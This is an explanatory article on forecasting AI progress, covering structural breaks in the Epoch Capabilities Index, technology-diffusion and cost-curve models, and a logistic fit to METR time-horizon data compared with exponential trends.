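At the end of 2025, a forecaster who knew nothing about structural breaks could have drawn one line through all the records and predicted 161. Adding the bend improves that forecast by 8 points, or about six months of progress at the new pace. This is a useful gain, but the forecast is still too low. Comparing the old slope with the new one would put the gain at 18 points, which exaggerates the benefit because nobody forecasting at that time would have ignored 20 months of results.

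Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks, so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable. Here the changes are small. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in the data used to fit the bend and 127.6 in the September 2026 data, and both versions set the scale using the same two models. One early record did change. The older data lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, while the newer data lists the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. Using the newer dates moves the best-fitting bend by only a few weeks.

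### Detecting a break is not foreseeing one

All these methods need data from after the break. The XPT closed in October 2022, so no test at the time could have found a break that came in 2024. Ho and colleagues show the same limit with a later cutoff. They extended the ECI's trend forward from the start of September 2024, days before the first reasoning models came out, and their projection for the following year was too low.

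Forecasters can still allow for breaks they cannot predict. Suppose the ECI has been rising by 14 points a year. Suppose also that there is a 15% chance the pace will rise to 22 next year, a 15% chance it will fall to 6, and a 70% chance it will stay the same, and that ordinary scatter adds an error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. All of these numbers except the 14 are invented.

| | No breaks possible | Breaks possible in both directions |
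|---|---|---|
| Median gain | 14 points | 14 points |
| 90% range | 10 to 18 points | 5 to 23 points |
| Chance of gaining more than 20 points | 1% | 12% |

If breaks are equally likely in both directions, allowing for them widens the forecast range but doesn't change the median. Even if the chance of a faster pace is 25% and the chance of a slower one only 5%, the median rises by less than one point. Allowing for breaks would therefore have done little to correct median forecasts that were too low. It matters much more for yes-or-no questions about unlikely achievements, where a forecaster who ignores breaks may answer 1% instead of 12%.

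A forecaster needs a specific reason to think faster progress is more likely than not before raising the median much. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic may be such a reason. METR measured it against a period that began in March 2024, at about the time of the first break, so if the estimate is right, Anthropic's progress has accelerated a second time.

The public ECI data can't yet confirm a second break. The record rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, a rate of about 27 points a year, but the November record could be ordinary scatter, a level jump, or the start of a steeper slope.

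| Explanation of the November record | ECI in May 2027 | ECI in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the existing trend | 175 | 182 |
| Level jump, then 14 points a year | 181 | 188 |
| New slope of about 27 points a year | 188 | 201 |

A single record usually falls within about 5 points of the trend, so a score near 188 in May would be strong evidence of faster growth. A score of 178 would fit either of the first two explanations, and forecasters would have to wait for more models before they could tell the two explanations apart.

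## Can technology-diffusion models improve the forecasts?

The public ECI records cover only about five years, which is too short to show how long trends in AI usually last. Technology-diffusion models draw on longer histories of other products, from televisions to solar panels. Some describe adoption, which is how many people use a technology, and others describe changes in its cost or performance. A technology's cost can fall long before it is widely used. Solar panels, for example, became cheaper for decades before they supplied a noticeable share of the world's electricity.

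Cost models have forecast the prices of energy technologies more accurately than experts, and adoption models look useful for predicting the spread of AI. But when three researchers fitted an S-shaped adoption curve to METR's time horizons, the curve's value for late 2026 was too low by a factor of about eight.

### How a technology spreads

The simplest adoption model is the logistic curve. If N people use a technology and M people will eventually use it, the number of new users per year is

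dN/dt = kN(1 − N/M)

While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the number of users grows exponentially at rate k. Growth is fastest when half the eventual users have joined, then slows as fewer people remain to adopt. This produces the same S-shape as the ECI's scoring curve.

The logistic curve can't start from zero, because it assumes that every new user copies an existing one. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added people who adopt on their own:

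dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

The last bracket is the number of people who have not yet adopted. Each year, a fraction p of them adopt for reasons unrelated to other users, such as advertising. The term qN/M is the effect of imitation, which grows with the share of people who already use the product. If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic curve with k = q.

Suppose 100 million people will eventually buy a product, p is 0.01 and q is 0.5 (invented numbers). At launch, sales run at 1 million a year, all to people acting on their own. After five years, about 19 million people have bought it. Sales to imitators are now 7.6 million a year, while sales to people acting on their own are only 0.8 million. Total sales peak in the eighth year, when almost half of the eventual buyers have bought the product.

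A related model, by Fisher and Pry, treats progress as new products replacing old ones. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) objects that technologies don't only compete. In AI, for example, a new model replaces its predecessor but also makes coding software more useful.

Generative AI's share of US work hours rose from about 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% at the end of 2025. The table extrapolates from those two figures using logistic curves with three different ceilings.

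| Assumed ceiling | End of 2026 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of work hours | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| 20% of work hours | 7.5% | 15% |
| 100% of work hours | 7.7% | 23% |

The ceiling hardly affects the forecast for 2026, but it more than doubles the forecast for 2030. The growth rate is estimated from only two data points, so an error in either would change it. The ceiling may also rise as AI improves, because better models can do more kinds of work. Revenue is even harder to forecast because it depends on spending per user as well as the number of users.

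### Moore's law and Wright's law

Models of cost usually assume that it falls by a steady percentage. The engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and a Moore-type trend applies the same idea to other technologies:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year.

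Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, predicts cost from cumulative production instead of time. The cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20%, a $100 item will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two.

If production doubles on a regular schedule, Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast. They differ when production speeds up, because Wright's law then predicts that costs will fall faster. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is too high, the other's is usually too high by a similar amount. Choosing between them therefore removes little of the error.

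### How far wrong should a trend forecast be?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the error of a Moore-type forecast should grow with time. They assumed that each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks don't fade. A forecaster takes the latest cost and extends the average yearly change over the past m years. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is roughly

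σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict. The second comes from misjudging the trend itself, because a mistake in the yearly rate adds up over τ years. With five years of past changes, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead. At 20 years the second is four times the first.

To test the formula, they took 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, consumer goods and energy, and made 6,391 forecasts as if from various dates in the past. Each forecast used only six years of costs and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew about as the formula predicts as the forecasts went further ahead. But the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for these runs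 fitted well.

Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias. Further out, progress was slightly slower than forecast, the opposite of the error people have made about AI benchmarks. Some of the technologies had structural breaks, but not enough to make the method useless. Forecasts kept improving with more past data, up to 16 years.

Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have seen the whole record. The results therefore describe technologies known in hindsight to have kept improving, and may make forecasting look easier than it was.

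#### Solar panels to 2030

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They had 33 years of past changes, with an average μ of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15. The median forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt

The simple formula gives the error in the logarithm of the price a standard deviation of

0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.76

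Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises this to 1.03. The 95% range is then about $0.02 to $1.13, and there is a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The same calculation gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions, such as whether modules will cost less than a third of their 2013 price. That probability is 10% for 2018, 50% for 2024 and 72% for 2030. A forecaster who gets the trend right can still be wrong by several years about when the price crosses a threshold, and the method shows how likely such an error is.

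### When models beat people

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model forecasts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected expert forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies, generated model forecasts using only data from before various past years, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. They tested four models, some based on time and some on the amount of capacity installed, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

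Overall, the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained those costs more often. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Yet every method, including the models, underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. Six energy technologies are a small sample, and one boom in clean energy could have affected several of them.

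Official projections of solar adoption missed by much more. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but capacity grew by about 40% a year. The agency's projections in later years were also too low. It bases its main scenarios on existing or announced government policies and doesn't present them as predictions, but many people used them that way.

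A forecaster who had extended solar's recent growth would have done much better, at least for a decade. But experts have been too optimistic about nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that forecasts of its US cost were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Extending the past trend would have helped there too, because costs had been rising.

### An S-curve for AI

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), had fitted an exponential curve in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. Ge and colleagues instead fitted a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint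 was 6 June 2025, which implies that growth had already begun to slow.

They didn't publish the curve's ceiling, but we can estimate it by doubling the curve's value at its midpoint, 6 June, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling there. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured 50% time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June. The ceiling is therefore about 3.4 hours, and the curve would have nearly reached it by late 2026.

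The table compares this with two exponential forecasts. Both start from the 2.9 hours that the course page *AI Doubling Rate* lists for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the researchers' data. The shorter doubling time is Redwood Research's estimate from August 2025, so forecasters could have used it.

| Method | 50% time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 9.5 hours |
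| Doubling every 135 days | 19 hours |
| METR's estimate for the best public models | Up to 27 hours |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because Kinniment and colleagues used new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that many of these would take people far longer than the original ones. METR needed new tasks because its earlier set had only about 230, none longer than 30 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty.

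The change of tasks doesn't account for the logistic curve's error, though, because a model had exceeded the curve's ceiling before METR made the change. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and ten weeks before the paper appeared. *AI Doubling Rate* lists it at 4.8 hours. In the month the paper came out, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

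Ge and colleagues presented the curve to show that the exponential forecasts were fragile, not as a firm forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They were right that a good fit to past data doesn't prove a trend will continue, but their own curve turned out to be more fragile than the exponential forecasts.

#### Why the same data gave two answers

METR had also tried a logistic curve, and its midpoint was far in the future. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scale on which errors were measured. METR fitted its main trend by minimising errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fit.

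If a curve predicts half a minute for a model whose time horizon is 5 minutes, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the squared error is only 20. If it is just 10% too low for GPT-5, whose time horizon is 137 minutes, the squared error is 188. A curve fitted to minimise squared error will therefore follow a few models from 2025 closely and may miss most of the earlier history. Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, but METR had not been trying to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested each curve on the same data they used to fit it.

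#### How much error should forecasters have expected?

The seven-month trend was also too low, by a factor of almost three. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger yearly shocks. Their approximate rule is

σ = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

where the rate is again a change in the logarithm. Doubling every seven months is a rate of 1.19, which gives a σ of 0.92. With six years of past changes and a forecast one year ahead, the simple error formula gives

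0.92 × √(1 + 1/6) = 1.0

One standard deviation is therefore a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, so with a forecast of 9.5 hours, the result has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 3.5 and 26 hours. METR's result of 27 hours is just above that range, which is an ordinary error for such a fast-moving technology.

This applies the rule far outside the data behind it. The rule describes costs rather than capability, and DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, had a rate of only 0.84. Still, the result suggests that a forecaster who relied on other technologies' records should have given a very wide range for AI even one year ahead, though it gives no reason to have raised the median.

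### Why nobody can see the ceiling early

Growth curves with very different ceilings look almost the same until growth slows. In the invented example below, all three quantities start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
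| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

The columns differ by at most 6% after three years, but after ten years the last column is 11 times the first. Early on, a logistic curve is nearly exponential, and its starting level depends on the combination of its ceiling and the date of its midpoint. A curve with a ceiling ten times higher can therefore fit the early data equally well if its midpoint is later by the right amount.

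The time horizon of a single model is far too uncertain to show a difference of 6%. Cotra explains that METR's test was almost saturated by the time of Opus 4.6, which makes it hard to tell strong models apart. A shortage of long tasks could even make progress appear to level off when it hasn't.

Adoption curves have the same problem, but forecasters can often use other information to put an upper bound on the ceiling. For example, a country has a known number of workers and households, and AI can't account for more than 100% of work hours. Nobody knows a comparable limit for the length of task an AI system could complete.

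### One S-curve after another

Ge and colleagues built a second model that allows for new methods. It treats an AI system's time horizon as its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, with each following its own S-curve. They estimated that basic ability passed the midpoint of its curve in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The model's forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to about six hours by that July, half of what METR had already measured for Opus 4.6 in February.

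The idea behind this model is still useful because it shows how a long exponential trend can come from methods that each eventually stop producing gains. In an invented example, three methods each eventually multiply capability by ten, and each becomes important two years after the previous one.

| Year | First method | Second method | Third method | Combined capability | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
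| 0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | – |
| 2 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 19 | 9 times |
| 4 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 185 | 10 times |
| 6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 891 | 5 times |
| 8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 998 | 1.1 times |

By year 4 the first method has stopped adding anything, but combined capability has grown about tenfold every two years. A forecaster who studied only the first method would have predicted a plateau too early. Forecasts based only on the combined trend would have done well until year 4 but been almost 20 times too high for year 8. Whether the trend continues depends on a fourth method, and the table doesn't show whether one is coming.

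Several XPT teams made the first mistake in 2022, when they forecast slow progress and argued that AI would need a breakthrough. Reasoning models then arrived in 2024. The teams may have been right that existing methods would not be enough, but they were wrong about how long the next method would take. Someone who extended the overall trend was assuming, perhaps without realising it, that new methods would keep arriving soon enough to sustain it.

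Diffusion models can't predict when a sudden jump in AI capability will happen, because the Bass equation needs an existing product and Wright's law needs data on past production. Ge and colleagues say that judging whether another breakthrough of similar size is likely takes knowledge of the field.

Technology-diffusion models are better suited to forecasting what happens after a method exists, including how its cost will fall, how many people will use it and, with an assumption about spending per user, how much revenue it will bring in. Forecasters still have to measure the right thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's use in their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates for the same AI models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as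 long as Google's.

Those ratios are probably too high. Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements, and his conversion gives the best model on 1 September a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. METR's longest estimate in November was about the same, but at 50% success. A model's 80% time horizon is usually much shorter than its 50% one. GPT-5's, for example, was 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%.

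A smaller gap would still matter for forecasts of adoption. METR also asked AI models to design new tests of AI, a task with no automatic way to check the answer, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A forecaster who relied on the benchmark trend alone would probably expect companies to hand such work to AI sooner than they will.
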